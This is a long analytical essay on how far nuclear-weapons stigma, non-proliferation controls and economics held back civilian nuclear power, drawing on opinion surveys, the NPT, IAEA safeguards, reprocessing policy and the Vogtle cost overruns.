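In *Nuclear Fear* (1988), the historian Spencer Weart made the best-known case that much of the fear of reactors is displaced fear of nuclear war. The book studies how newspapers, films, novels and advertisements pictured radiation and nuclear disaster. His argument is plausible partly because a worried person could campaign against a local power station but could do very little about a Soviet missile. *Nuclear fear revisited* (Crease, 2010) reviews the book and Weart's later work.

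Weart's main evidence is that fear of reactors declined after 1986, when Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik and the Cold War began to wind down. But Chernobyl happened in the same year, and Weart thinks the accident also eventually reduced public concern, because the industry stopped making its grandest promises and there were fewer new reactors for people to oppose. Because the two events came so close together, we cannot tell from the polls how much of the decline was due to the easing threat of war.

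Weart also found that the plots of nuclear disaster stories are older than the bomb. Their scientists, who unleash a force they can't control, resemble the magicians and alchemists of earlier tales. If he is right, people would feel some of the same fear about any powerful and mysterious technology, even one with no military past.

Surveys show that many people connect reactors with bombs. De Kirby and Nordhaus (2022) report in *Nuclear Cognition*, a Breakthrough Institute review of opinion research, that "war" and "bomb" were among the words people most often associated with nuclear energy in a 2015 study. They add that positive associations are nearly as common as negative ones. Support rises when a pollster mentions generating electricity. This wording may stop people from thinking of weapons, or it may remind them of a benefit.

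### What people dread about reactors

Dread is the part of people's aversion to a risk that expected deaths do not explain. In the late 1970s the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and their colleagues developed a way to study it. They asked people to rank 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations to handguns, by risk. Participants gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so 20 meant twice as risky.

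Participants then rated each item on nine seven-point scales. These covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, how soon it kills, how well scientists and the people exposed understand it, whether skill can prevent harm, how new it is, whether it kills many people at once, whether people dread it at a gut level, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers used factor analysis, which summarizes many related ratings with a few underlying scores. They found two, which they called "dread", which is high for risks that seem catastrophic and deadly, and "unknown", which is high for risks that seem new, delayed and poorly understood.

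Nuclear power rated at or near the worst end of every scale. In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic and his colleagues reported that students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, ranked it the riskiest of the 30 items. Active Club members ranked it eighth, and experts judged it much less risky than the public did. The experts' scores closely followed each activity's annual deaths, but the public's followed them only loosely. X-rays also expose people to radiation yet got much milder ratings, so radiation alone cannot explain the dread.

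The researchers also asked how many people each technology would kill in a disastrous year. For nuclear power, almost 40 percent of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths, and over 25 percent expected at least 100,000. A government study of reactor safety had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in any year. That estimate leaves out later deaths from cancer, so the comparison is a little unfair to the public. But 100,000 deaths is closer to the toll of an atomic bomb dropped on a city than to that of any reactor accident, so some respondents may have been imagining something like a bomb. None of the nine scales mentions weapons, so the ratings cannot settle the question.

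In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study online in 2013 with a small sample of 75 Americans. Nuclear power came second to handguns in perceived risk and still had the highest dread rating of the 30 items, at 5.3 out of 7. But participants now thought that science understood its risks about as well as those of the other items. Although nuclear power was the most dreaded item, participants who had rated the risks said, on average, that it needed to be about 2.5 times safer, compared with almost 8 times for motor vehicles.

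### How much the word "nuclear" changes people's choices

To measure dread directly, Abdulla, Vaishnav and colleagues (2019), in *Limits to deployment of nuclear power for decarbonization*, asked 1,226 Americans to choose a mix of power sources for the United States that would cut carbon dioxide emissions by 50 percent by 2050. Half the participants saw the names of the sources, such as wind, coal and nuclear, while the other half saw only information about each source's risks. Both groups got the same statistics, including the number of deaths in each technology's worst accident, according to Dove and Clark, in *Public's Dread of Nuclear Power Limits its Use*. Any difference between the groups should therefore come from the names.

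People who saw the names chose a nuclear share of the country's electricity that was 6.6 percentage points lower. Axios' *How the nuclear "dread" zone handicaps public support* (2019) reports that the researchers equated the effect with 40 large reactors. The two figures are consistent, since another 40 reactors with the same output as today's would supply about 7 percent of American electricity.

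The researchers also say that dread leads people to choose 40 percent less nuclear generation in 2050, which is harder to reconcile with their other figures. A gap of 6.6 percentage points is a 40 percent cut only if nuclear power's share would otherwise be 16.5 percent. Axios reports that the share without dread would be over 25 percent, which would make the cut only about a quarter, so the gap in percentage points is the safer figure.

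The experiment shows that the name "nuclear" puts people off even when they know the accident record, but not why. The name may bring to mind bombs, but also meltdowns, waste or distrust of the companies and agencies that run reactors. Some of these concerns are reasonable, because a table of past deaths leaves out the long-lived waste. If weapons accounted for, say, a third of the effect, they would explain 2.2 points, or about 13 reactors.

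Values that have little to do with bombs also shape opinion. In Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025), 74 percent of men and 44 percent of women favoured more nuclear plants. De Kirby and Nordhaus cite the legal scholar Dan Kahan's finding that beliefs about hierarchy and individual freedom explained almost all the differences between the sexes and between racial groups. People who distrust markets and established authority tend to see more danger in technologies that large institutions control.

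### Do opinions about bombs and reactors move together?

Baron and Herzog (2020), in *Public Opinion on Nuclear Energy and Nuclear Weapons*, looked specifically for the effect of weapons. Their survey experiment on a nationally representative sample of 904 Americans found that attitudes to nuclear weapons and nuclear power are related. That relationship alone does not show the cause. Dislike of bombs could spread to reactors, dislike of reactors could spread to bombs, or distrust of the government could produce both.

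In an exploratory experiment with 1,003 people, Baron and Herzog tested persuasive information about nuclear power and nuclear weapons. Information about either one changed opinions of the other. They concluded that the two are psychologically linked and that attitudes to weapons may even drive attitudes to power. In a later experiment with several stages, Baron (2022), in *Dynamic Constraint and the Politics of Nuclear Attitudes*, again found that messages about either technology could shift views of the other. Baron also describes how supporters and opponents of nuclear power tried over the years to change how closely the public associated it with weapons.

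These experiments are the best evidence that the stigma exists, because they test the influence of weapons instead of inferring it from general dread. They are weaker evidence of how deep it goes, since many people's views on nuclear power shift easily. Bisconti (2026), in *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey*, reports that when her firm showed people one graph the year before of how steadily different kinds of power plant run, the share strongly in favour of nuclear power rose from 29 to 44 percent, and the share opposed fell from 28 to 15 percent. A shift after reading about weapons therefore need not reflect a lifelong fear of them.

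Surveys about specific worries also suggest that weapons were not the main reason people opposed nuclear power. Kuhika Gupta, Joe Ripberger and their colleagues at the University of Oklahoma surveyed Americans every year from 2006 to 2022. In Innovation News Network, they report that worry about an accident with a large release of radiation best predicted whether someone supported nuclear power. Worry about accidents while moving or storing used fuel predicted it almost as well. Worry that someone would divert used fuel to make weapons and worry about terrorist attacks on plants were weaker predictors.

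This is strong evidence that fear of misuse is not the main reason people oppose reactors. It is weaker evidence against stigma as a cause, because Hiroshima can make reactors seem sinister even to someone who never thinks about stolen plutonium. That feeling might show up in a survey as worry about accidents.

Opponents of nuclear power seldom give weapons as their reason. When Pew asked opponents of new plants for their reasons in their own words, 44 percent mentioned safety, 14 percent the environment and 14 percent waste. In Bisconti's 2026 survey, opponents mostly cited a general sense of danger. Bisconti nevertheless sees stigma in the gap between the 77 percent of respondents who favoured nuclear energy and the 58 percent who thought most people in their community did. People may be reluctant to admit their support, or they may just remember a time when nuclear power was less popular.

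### Fifty years of polls

Until 1977 or 1978, polls consistently found that 70 to 80 percent of Americans supported nuclear power, according to de Kirby and Nordhaus. Some polls in the mid-to-late 1980s put support below 40 percent. It recovered to about 50 percent in the early 1990s and has moved up and down since.

Accidents explain part of the public's turn against nuclear power. The share of Americans who told Gallup they would oppose a plant in their area rose from 45 percent in 1976 to 60 percent in 1979 and 73 percent two months after Chernobyl. But support had dropped by 10 to 20 points in the decade before Three Mile Island, and it fell more in the few years before Chernobyl than afterwards. Some polls showed it rising in the six months after Chernobyl. Fukushima had a clearer effect. In the Oklahoma surveys, more than half of those with an opinion supported new reactors from 2006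 to 2010, but support then fell below half and stayed there for nearly a decade.

Energy prices and shortages affect public support for nuclear power about as much as accidents do. De Kirby and Nordhaus cite an analysis of nearly half a century of polls in which worries about energy security explained roughly as much of the variation in support as all three accidents together. They also cite a review of many studies, which found that people's acceptance of nuclear power depends more on the benefits they see than on the risks.

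Recent polls show that support for nuclear power has risen, but by different amounts. Gallup, which pays for its own environment poll, published results in *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* and *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026). Pew gets most of its money from the Pew Charitable Trusts, a charity. Bisconti names no outside sponsor for the 2026 survey, but her firm has often polled for the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group.

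| Poll and question | Earlier share in favour (%) | Latest share in favour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bisconti: using nuclear energy | about 50 (1983) | 77 (May 2026) |
| Gallup: using nuclear energy | 57 (1994), 62 (2010) | 61 (March 2025) |
| Pew Research Center: more nuclear plants | 43 (2020) | 59 (spring 2025) |
| Gallup: more emphasis on nuclear power | 37 (2013) | 46 (March 2026) |
| Gallup: a nuclear plant in their own area | 34 (2001) | 45 (March 2026) |

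Bisconti's record figure is 16 points above Gallup's for a very similar question. Everyone in Bisconti's results either favours or opposes nuclear energy, while some of Gallup's respondents gave no opinion, but leaving them out would raise Gallup's figure only to 64 percent. The polls were also 14 months apart, and Gallup interviews a random sample by telephone while Bisconti uses an online panel. Gallup and Pew are the better guides to the level of support, and neither depends on the industry for money.

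### Popular in the most frightening years

Nuclear power was popular in the United States when people were most afraid of the bomb, which suggests that weapons stigma did not turn the public against reactors. In the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed hydrogen bombs, and their tests spread fallout around the world. Public feeling against nuclear weapons grew in Western countries, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American defence think tank. In 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the two countries close to war, but large majorities of Americans went on supporting nuclear power for another 15 years.

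The association with weapons may have taken years to turn people against nuclear power. Few people lived near a reactor in 1960, and the protesters of the 1970s had grown up with the threat of nuclear war. But something else, such as plans for hundreds of plants or a frightening accident, would still have had to trigger the opposition.

The collapse in orders is harder for the theory to explain. It came by 1975, when at least 70 percent of Americans still supported nuclear power, so majority opposition cannot have caused it. A minority could still have slowed projects through hearings and lawsuits, and de Kirby and Nordhaus argue that educated and politically active people began to divide over nuclear power in the 1960s. But the objections that delayed permits the most were about accidents.

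Later changes in opinion do not follow fear of the bomb either. Support fell below 40 percent for a time in the late 1990s, after the Cold War had ended. In Gallup's polls, it rose from an even split in 2001 to 62 percent in 2010, although the American government had justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq partly by warning of Iraqi nuclear weapons. In March 2026, a few weeks into a military conflict between the United States and Iran, Pew Research Center's *Americans' Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026) found that 54 percent of Republicans and 38 percent of Democrats wanted the government to encourage nuclear power, up from 42 and 32 percent in 2022. The conflict had pushed up energy prices, and people's wish for reliable power may have outweighed any worry about nuclear weapons.

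Countries with and without nuclear weapons have both built reactors and turned away from them.

| | Kept building for decades or expanded quickly | Stopped building or closed plants |
|---|---|---|
| Has nuclear weapons | China, India | United States |
| Has no nuclear weapons | South Korea, United Arab Emirates | Germany, Italy |

Japan is the hardest case for the theory that the link with nuclear weapons turned the public against nuclear power, because it is the only country to have suffered a nuclear attack, yet it relied heavily on reactors until Fukushima. South Korea had the highest support for nuclear power of 18 countries in a 2005 survey, while hostile North Korea was developing bombs across the border. The United Arab Emirates went from no nuclear power to meeting 23 percent of its electricity demand with it in five years, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *The Role of Nuclear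 Energy in Powering Energy Abundance for Emerging Economies* (2025).

A country's arsenal is a poor measure of how much its people fear nuclear war. West Germany had no nuclear weapons but would have been a battlefield in a war between the superpowers, so the stigma that weapons gave nuclear power may have been stronger there than in France, which had its own arsenal. But Japan built reactors even after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, because its government wanted the electricity.

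Advocates of nuclear power often overlook this gap between public feeling and policy. The Tony Blair Institute's *A New Nuclear Age* blames safety concerns and ideological opposition for deterring governments from nuclear power. Public opinion did deter governments in Germany and Italy, but in both countries an accident came first. Axios pointed out in 2019 that high construction costs and cheap competitors were hurting American nuclear power more than public fear was.

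The experiment by Abdulla and colleagues gives a rough upper limit on how many reactors the United States could be losing to stigma today. Even if the link with weapons caused the whole 6.6-point gap, and utilities built exactly what the public preferred, the loss would be about 40 reactors, a third as many as American utilities cancelled. The true figure is probably much smaller, because the name also makes people think of accidents and waste. Dread may have been stronger in the 1970s, but falling demand and a shortage of money were already stopping orders then. Stigma is more likely to have mattered after 1979, when it could have made a meltdown more frightening and so added to the pressure for stricter rules on plants already under construction.

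## Controls meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons

Governments have restricted parts of nuclear technology through treaties, export rules and budget decisions to keep more countries from building bombs. Public opinion plays little part in these restrictions, and the motive is rarely in doubt, because the officials who imposed them usually cited the risk of nuclear weapons. It is harder to estimate how much useful energy the restrictions prevented.

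### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968. Its text, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, defines nuclear-weapon states as those that exploded a nuclear device before 1967. These are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspection of all their nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article III adds that inspections must avoid hampering economic development, so the drafters already had in mind the risk that controls could hold back useful technology.

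The Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves open whether the right to peaceful nuclear energy covers plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium. A country that owns such a plant can obey the treaty until it is weeks from a bomb, then withdraw on three months' notice. The United States has long discouraged other countries from building such plants. In May 2026, Iran's UN mission in Vienna (2026) argued that the right extends to a full national fuel cycle and accused a group of states of demonising it.

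### How inspectors look for missing material

International safeguards are the inspections and accounts that the IAEA uses to verify that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA's safeguards glossary sets the amount of each material that could be enough for one bomb and estimates how long a prepared government would need to turn it into bomb parts.

| Material | Enough for one bomb | Time to make bomb parts |
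|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Separated plutonium oxide | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium inside used fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Metal enriched to 20 percent or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These times determine how often inspectors should check. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the time allowed for detecting a diversion should roughly match the conversion time. The IAEA has traditionally aimed to check separated plutonium monthly and used fuel every three months. A government that diverted plutonium oxide just after a monthly visit could finish converting it before the next visit.

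Reactors are fairly easy to inspect. The government declares its material and the design of the plant, and inspectors count the fuel assemblies, the bundles of rods that hold the uranium. Between visits, cameras watch the storage pool and seals show whether anyone has opened a container. Used fuel is about 1 percent plutonium, so a thief would need about 800 kilograms of it, or roughly two dangerously radioactive assemblies, to make one bomb. In 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

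A plant that handles liquids and powders has no assemblies to count, so inspectors have to balance its books:

Unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Measurement errors keep a reprocessing plant's plutonium accounts from balancing exactly. A plant that reprocesses 1,000 tonnes of used fuel a year separates about 10 tonnes of plutonium. If its measurements are accurate to 1 percent, the accounts could be off by 100 kilograms, enough for 12 bombs. Inspectors can reduce this uncertainty by balancing the accounts more often and watching the process, but they can't remove it.

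Safeguards also depend on inspectors' access. Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent when Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025, according to Space War's *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites*. That is enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's measure. In September 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said it had been unable to verify Iran's programme for over a year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi*. The missing uranium came from enrichment plants, not from Iran's power reactor.

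### Why the United States gave up reprocessing

American planners once assumed that utilities would reprocess their used fuel. They expected as many as 1,000 reactors by 2000 and thought uranium was scarce, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Considerations for Reprocessing of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2025).

The first companies to try reprocessing nuclear fuel failed before weapons policy restricted them. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing* (2008) dates the closure of the West Valley plant in New York to 1972, when stricter safety rules required changes that its owner never completed. That year General Electric also decided not to run a plant it was building at Morris, Illinois. Only Barnwell, a much larger plant that Allied-General Nuclear Services had begun in South Carolina in 1970, was still going ahead.

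In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In September 1976 President Ford's advisers Scowcroft, Cannon and Lynn warned him in *Nuclear Policy* (1976) that proliferation was a growing threat because more countries were learning to recover plutonium from used fuel. Ford announced in October that this recovery, called reprocessing, should not go ahead unless the world could control the risk of proliferation. In April 1977 President Carter deferred it indefinitely and refused federal money for the reprocessing plant at Barnwell, South Carolina.

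Fear of the bomb therefore stopped reprocessing in 1977, but it doesn't explain why nobody resumed it. President Reagan lifted the ban on 8 October 1981. A week later Barnwell's backers told the energy secretary that reprocessing was commercially impracticable and halted the project. They may also have feared that a later president would restore the ban. That fear would have been reasonable, since in 1992 President George H. W. Bush blocked a plan to send the barely used fuel from Shoreham, the abandoned Long Island reactor, to France for reprocessing. But demand stayed weak for decades. In 2021 the NRC stopped writing rules for reprocessing plants because so few companies were interested.

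Reprocessing pays if new uranium is expensive. A 2003 Harvard study put the break-even price at $360 per kilogram, and in October 2024 uranium cost roughly half that. Orano, which reprocesses France's fuel and has an interest in defending the practice, says its method costs about the same as using fuel once and storing it. Even by that estimate, reprocessing would save little. Orano puts the cost of reprocessing at under 2 percent of the national electricity bill, or about €10 a year per household.

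France and Japan continued reprocessing spent fuel, so they show roughly what the United States gave up. France reprocesses more than 1,000 tonnes of fuel a year and gets 10 percent of its nuclear electricity from the recovered plutonium, according to Joule Post's *Can Nuclear Waste Be Recycled* (2026). This mostly saves uranium, because the same reactors could run on ordinary fuel. Japan began building a large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in 1993 and by 2024 had postponed its completion 27 times. The country has about 45 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it in Britain and France, and few reactors that can use it.

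Deferring reprocessing may have added more to American utilities' storage costs than to their fuel costs. They had built early reactors with small storage pools because they expected to send the used fuel away. In late 1977 the government said it would take the fuel, according to GAO (1978), but it never opened a permanent storage site. By September 2023 it had paid reactor owners about $10.6 billion for failing to collect the fuel. The deferral explains only part of these payments, because reprocessing would have emptied the pools but left waste that still needed permanent storage.

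If reprocessing costs more than it saves, the lost benefit (B in the test for distortion) is zero or negative. The restriction then did no economic damage, even if it prevented very little proliferation. That could change if uranium became scarce, or if reprocessing made waste much easier to bury.

American policy has since reversed. In June 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) was negotiating with companies to turn surplus plutonium into reactor fuel. Experts quoted in *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons* (Kovac, 2026) called the plan risky. In July five states offered to host sites that would include reprocessing, according to *Nuclear Waste Could Be Headed to Five States in New US Plan* (Natter, 2026).

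### The end of the Clinch River breeder

A breeder reactor makes more plutonium than it consumes, so it can in principle get energy from most of the uranium mined, instead of less than 1 percent. Recovering the plutonium requires reprocessing, so Carter's objection to reprocessing also applied to breeders. In 1977 he vetoed a bill that would have authorised the Clinch River breeder in Tennessee.

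Congress kept the Clinch River breeder reactor project going for six more years, and it ended under Reagan, who supported it. By then the estimated cost had risen from about $700 million to more than $3 billion. Growth in electricity demand had slowed and uranium was plentiful, so there was no uranium shortage for a breeder to solve. Carter's veto delayed the project, but by 1983 the cost alone gave senators a strong reason to end it.

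Breeders also did badly in countries that did not restrict them. France started up Superphénix, a full-sized breeder, in 1986 and closed it 12 years later after leaks and long shutdowns. Japan's Monju had a sodium fire in 1995 and ran for only about 250 days before the government decided in 2016 to scrap it. Russia still runs two breeders. An unrestricted American programme might have done better than the French and Japanese ones, but their record makes it unlikely that the United States lost much by restricting its own.

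### Export rules after India's test

India's test showed that a country could use imported civilian equipment to make nuclear weapons. The main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agreed to be cautious about selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. In 1978 Congress required buyers of American nuclear exports to promise not to reprocess the fuel without American consent.

The controls sometimes blocked fuel plants without blocking reactors. In 1976, American pressure led South Korea to give up a plan to buy a French reprocessing plant. South Korea went on to build more than 20 reactors at home and to export others.

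India, which never joined the treaty, lost much more because most suppliers stopped selling it reactors and uranium. It had planned 10,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000 but had only about 2,700. In 2008 its reactors were so short of uranium that they ran at about half their capacity. The suppliers exempted India from their rules that year, imports resumed, and within four years the reactors were running at nearly 80 percent. This recovery is unusually clear evidence that the controls had held back nuclear power, because the reactors already existed and lacked only fuel.

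Export rules explain only part of India's shortage of reactors. India received an exemption in 2008, but American and French companies had built no new reactors there by 2025, partly because Indian law could make suppliers pay for an accident. The embargo also gave other governments a reason not to develop nuclear weapons as India had, so the harm it did to India's nuclear power industry does not by itself show that it was a mistake.

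### Peaceful nuclear explosions

India called its 1974 test a peaceful nuclear explosion, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) provided for such explosions. Under Article V, countries without nuclear weapons were to receive the benefits of peaceful explosions at low cost, with no charge for research.

The United States began Project Plowshare in 1957 to find civilian uses for nuclear explosives, such as digging harbours and canals and releasing natural gas trapped in rock. In July 1962 its engineers set off a 104-kiloton device in Nevada, which left a crater about 390 metres wide and spread fallout over several states. Three later explosions, in New Mexico and Colorado, released some gas, but it was slightly radioactive and no utility sold it. The programme ended in 1977 after 27 tests. The Soviet Union carried out more than 120 civilian nuclear explosions from 1965 to 1988. Its engineers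 made a reservoir, put out burning gas wells, created underground storage and used the shock waves to map rock.

The digging projects ended mainly because of fallout, since an explosion has to break the surface to make a canal. The 1963 test-ban treaty also forbade explosions that spread radioactive debris across borders. The treaty did not stop the gas experiments, which took place deep underground. Those failed because the gas was contaminated and too expensive.

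Weapons policy mattered more in the Soviet Union, where engineers did not have to win over customers or compete on price. They continued civilian nuclear explosions for 11 years after Plowshare ended and stopped when Mikhail Gorbachev was seeking an end to nuclear testing. The test-ban treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, would forbid all nuclear explosions, including civilian ones. Its drafters had good reason to include those, since a device that can dig a canal can also destroy a city, and any civilian test could teach its makers about weapons. Fear of misuse probably suppressed some Soviet uses, but other methods could do most of the same jobs.

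### Did economics matter more than the controls?

Henry Sokolski, who runs an American research centre on nuclear proliferation, argued in a 2010 essay for the Hoover Institution that market economics had limited nuclear programmes more than any other force. Governments and industry had expected 4,000 nuclear plants worldwide by 2000, but almost 90 percent of them were never built. He blames cheap fossil fuels, rising construction costs and poor operating experience, including accidents. He argues that poor economics also slowed the spread of weapons, because fewer countries acquired large nuclear industries.

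He doesn't measure how much the controls contributed, and he is arguing for governments to stop subsidising reactors. Still, the American record supports him. The stall was largest in the United States, where no weapons control prevented a utility from ordering an ordinary reactor.

Stirling and Johnstone (2018), in *A Global Picture of Industrial Interdependencies Between Civil and Military Nuclear Infrastructures*, argue that the link with weapons has sustained civilian nuclear power. Countries with nuclear-powered submarines need reactor engineers, specialist factories and training courses. A civilian industry helps pay for these, so governments support it even when its electricity is expensive. Rolls-Royce, which makes Britain's submarine reactors, has argued that building small civilian ones would relieve the defence ministry of maintaining skills. In 2017 a report launched by Ernest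 Moniz, a former American energy secretary, made a similar argument about the US Navy's suppliers.

They also found that the five largest plans for new reactors were in China, Russia, India, the United States and Britain, all of which have nuclear weapons. They call this pattern circumstantial. Large countries tend to have both strong armed forces and high demand for electricity, and declared plans are a poor guide to what gets built. The American plans came to 33,100 megawatts, but utilities have since finished only the two Vogtle reactors, about 2,200 megawatts. The United States also ran a large fleet of nuclear submarines throughout the decades when nobody there started building a power reactor.

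The two arguments are compatible. Poor economics can stop most projects while a few go ahead for military reasons. Stirling and Johnstone's best evidence comes from Britain, and it explains why a government might pay for a few expensive reactors, but not why a country would build dozens. Military support also doesn't offset suppression caused by fear of misuse, since nuclear navies could have existed without that fear.

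### Why ordinary reactors mostly escaped

Controls on the spread of nuclear weapons plausibly held back American reprocessing for about five years, along with fuel plants in countries such as South Korea and some Soviet explosions. Their most serious effect was plausibly on India's power programme. Most other countries could still buy ordinary reactors because the controls concentrated on enrichment and reprocessing, which produce material usable in bombs.

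A utility can buy nuclear fuel without owning the plant that makes it. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates promised the United States that it would neither enrich uranium nor reprocess used fuel, and it then bought four large reactors from South Korea. It gave up little by making this promise because other countries sold enriched uranium at a reasonable price. India couldn't rely on imports in the same way because suppliers withheld fuel as well as the plants to make it.

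## What the attempted revival of nuclear power shows about the causes

India's reactors produced more power once suppliers sold the country uranium again, so the embargo had been limiting their output. The United States has twice eased obstacles that supporters of nuclear power blamed for the stall in construction, first around 2005 and again since 2024. If fear and slow licensing were the main obstacles, utilities should have started building reactors again both times.

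### Twenty-eight applications and two reactors

The first revival began with a change in licensing. In 1992 Congress wrote into law a combined licence, under which the NRC approves construction and operation together, before the utility spends most of its money. Pielke explains that the aim was to stop opponents from reopening settled questions when a plant was nearly finished. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 added tax credits, loan guarantees and insurance against regulatory delays, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2018). Gas was also expensive, utilities expected limits on emissions from coal, and most Americans supported nuclear power.

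Companies announced plans for as many as 31 reactors. The NRC accepted 18 applications covering 28 of them, then suspended or cancelled ten of its reviews at the applicants' request. Builders finished only two of the 28, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, and abandoned two more of the same design in South Carolina in July 2017. TVA also completed Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee, but construction on that reactor began during the first boom.

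Some companies got through licensing, the supposed obstacle, and still did not build. NEI's *New Nuclear Plant Status*, a list from the industry's lobby group, includes eight reactors that had licences but no construction under way.

The reviews were still slow. Vogtle's took almost four years and the one for the Lee plant in South Carolina took nine, although applicants who had lost interest had little reason to hurry. Pielke calculates that each extra year of review adds about $700 million to a $10 billion project at 7 percent interest, but this assumes the company has already borrowed the whole $10 billion. If it has spent only a tenth of that before construction, the extra year costs about $70 million. The better argument against slow licensing is that it made companies miss the few years when reactors looked like a good investment.

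### Cheap gas, weak demand and Fukushima

Holt reported in June 2012 that falling gas prices had helped put most of the projects on hold. By a rough calculation, a gas plant is cheaper than a reactor even when gas is expensive and the reactor comes in on budget. Vogtle's original budget of $14 billion for 2,228 megawatts comes to about $6,300 per kilowatt. At a 7 percent return, with the plant running 92 percent of the time, investors need about $55 per megawatt-hour before paying for uranium, staff or repairs. Pielke puts the cost of a new gas plant at $898 per kilowatt in 2023, which needs only $8 per megawatt-hour on the same terms. Fuel adds $13 at the average gas price of 2020 and $44 at the much higher price of 2022, for a total of $21 to $52.

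Weak demand also contributed. In August 2009, with its electricity sales falling, TVA cut its plans for the Bellefonte site in Alabama from four reactors to one. In 2016, it withdrew its application for two new reactors there, according to the NRC.

The retreat began before the Fukushima accident. Constellation gave up its plan for a third reactor at Calvert Cliffs in October 2010, five months before the accident, because it objected to the terms of a federal loan guarantee. Dominion slowed its project at North Anna, Virginia, in the same month. The NRC licensed the reactors in Georgia and South Carolina about a year after the accident. Fukushima directly hurt a project in Texas, because one of the partners was TEPCO, which owned the ruined plant, but cheap electricity in Texas was already making that project hard to finance.

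The two projects that went ahead were in southeastern states where utilities kept regional monopolies and could pass costs on to their customers. A company selling power in a competitive market had no such protection.

### What went wrong at Vogtle

Vogtle's owners expected the new reactors to start in 2016 and 2017, according to EIA's *Plant Vogtle Unit 4 begins commercial operation* (2024). Both started about seven years late. The usual cost figure of about $35 billion is an Associated Press calculation, reported in WABE's *A second new nuclear reactor is completed Georgia*. It adds the $31 billion the owners were due to pay to the $3.7 billion Westinghouse had paid them to get out of its contract.

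Westinghouse had agreed to design and build the plant at a fixed price, and the losses drove it into bankruptcy in 2017. Southern Company, whose subsidiary Georgia Power is the largest owner, took over and raised the budget to about $26 billion. *Pathways to Commercial Liftoff*, a 2024 report by the Department of Energy, points out that some of the overrun came from an initial underestimate, because the owners set the first budget before engineers had finished the design.

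The department names seven root causes and thinks the project's leaders could mostly have controlled six of them:

- Engineers had not finished the design when construction began.
- Too few construction specialists had checked whether crews could build it efficiently.
- The schedule lacked detail and left no room for missed dates.
- Quality control and paperwork were poor.
- Managers assessed the risks badly.
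- The project did not have enough experienced workers.

The seventh was the Covid pandemic. In some periods, 40 to 80 percent of components failed their tests. Factory-built sections arrived late or incomplete because designers had changed the drawings after work on the sections began. Half the electricians left between the third unit and the fourth.

The combined licence was a reform meant to protect utilities from late changes, but it made late changes more expensive. It approves a detailed design in advance, so a builder who changes the details may have to ask the NRC to amend the licence. Vogtle's builders asked for about 200 amendments. The department estimates that using this licence with an unfinished design cost about $1,600 per kilowatt, roughly a tenth of the plant's overnight cost of $15,000 per kilowatt in 2024 dollars.

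Safety rules may have cost more than that. Pielke cites a 2010 estimate by NRC staff that quality-assurance rules add 15 to 25 percent to construction costs, compared with rules that vary with how much each part matters to safety. At 25 percent, the looser rules would have cut Vogtle's cost from $15,000 to $12,000 per kilowatt, still far too expensive to compete with gas.

These rules guard against accidents. In a 2023 post, Rod Adams, a supporter of nuclear power, makes the rare argument that the NRC's rule on aircraft striking a plant played a major role in Vogtle's delays and the failure in South Carolina. The department does not list the rule among the root causes it identifies, although redesigning to meet it could be one reason the drawings were late.

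The fourth unit cost about 20 percent less than the third, under the same regulator and with the same design. The two share some infrastructure, so the comparison is imprecise, but the obvious explanation is that the builders had practice from the third.

### The same reactor in China

Vogtle's reactors are AP1000s. Chinese builders also built this model at Sanmen, so the reactor design can't explain differences between the two projects.

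The best figures come from the published estimates collected in *Flexible nuclear power and fluctuating renewables?* (2023). Sanmen's overnight cost was $3,270 per kilowatt. Estimates for Vogtle, the American plant, range from the official $7,956 to $12,000, which is 2.4 to 3.7 times as much.

Fear of accidents shaped the AP1000's containment and emergency cooling, but the Chinese plant has the same features, so they cannot account for the gap. The remaining possible causes are wages, suppliers, management and the way inspectors work on site. The comparison cannot separate their effects, and Chinese cost figures are hard to audit. Vogtle's management was also not the only source of trouble with the AP1000. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) describes late modules and problems with the reactor coolant pumps.

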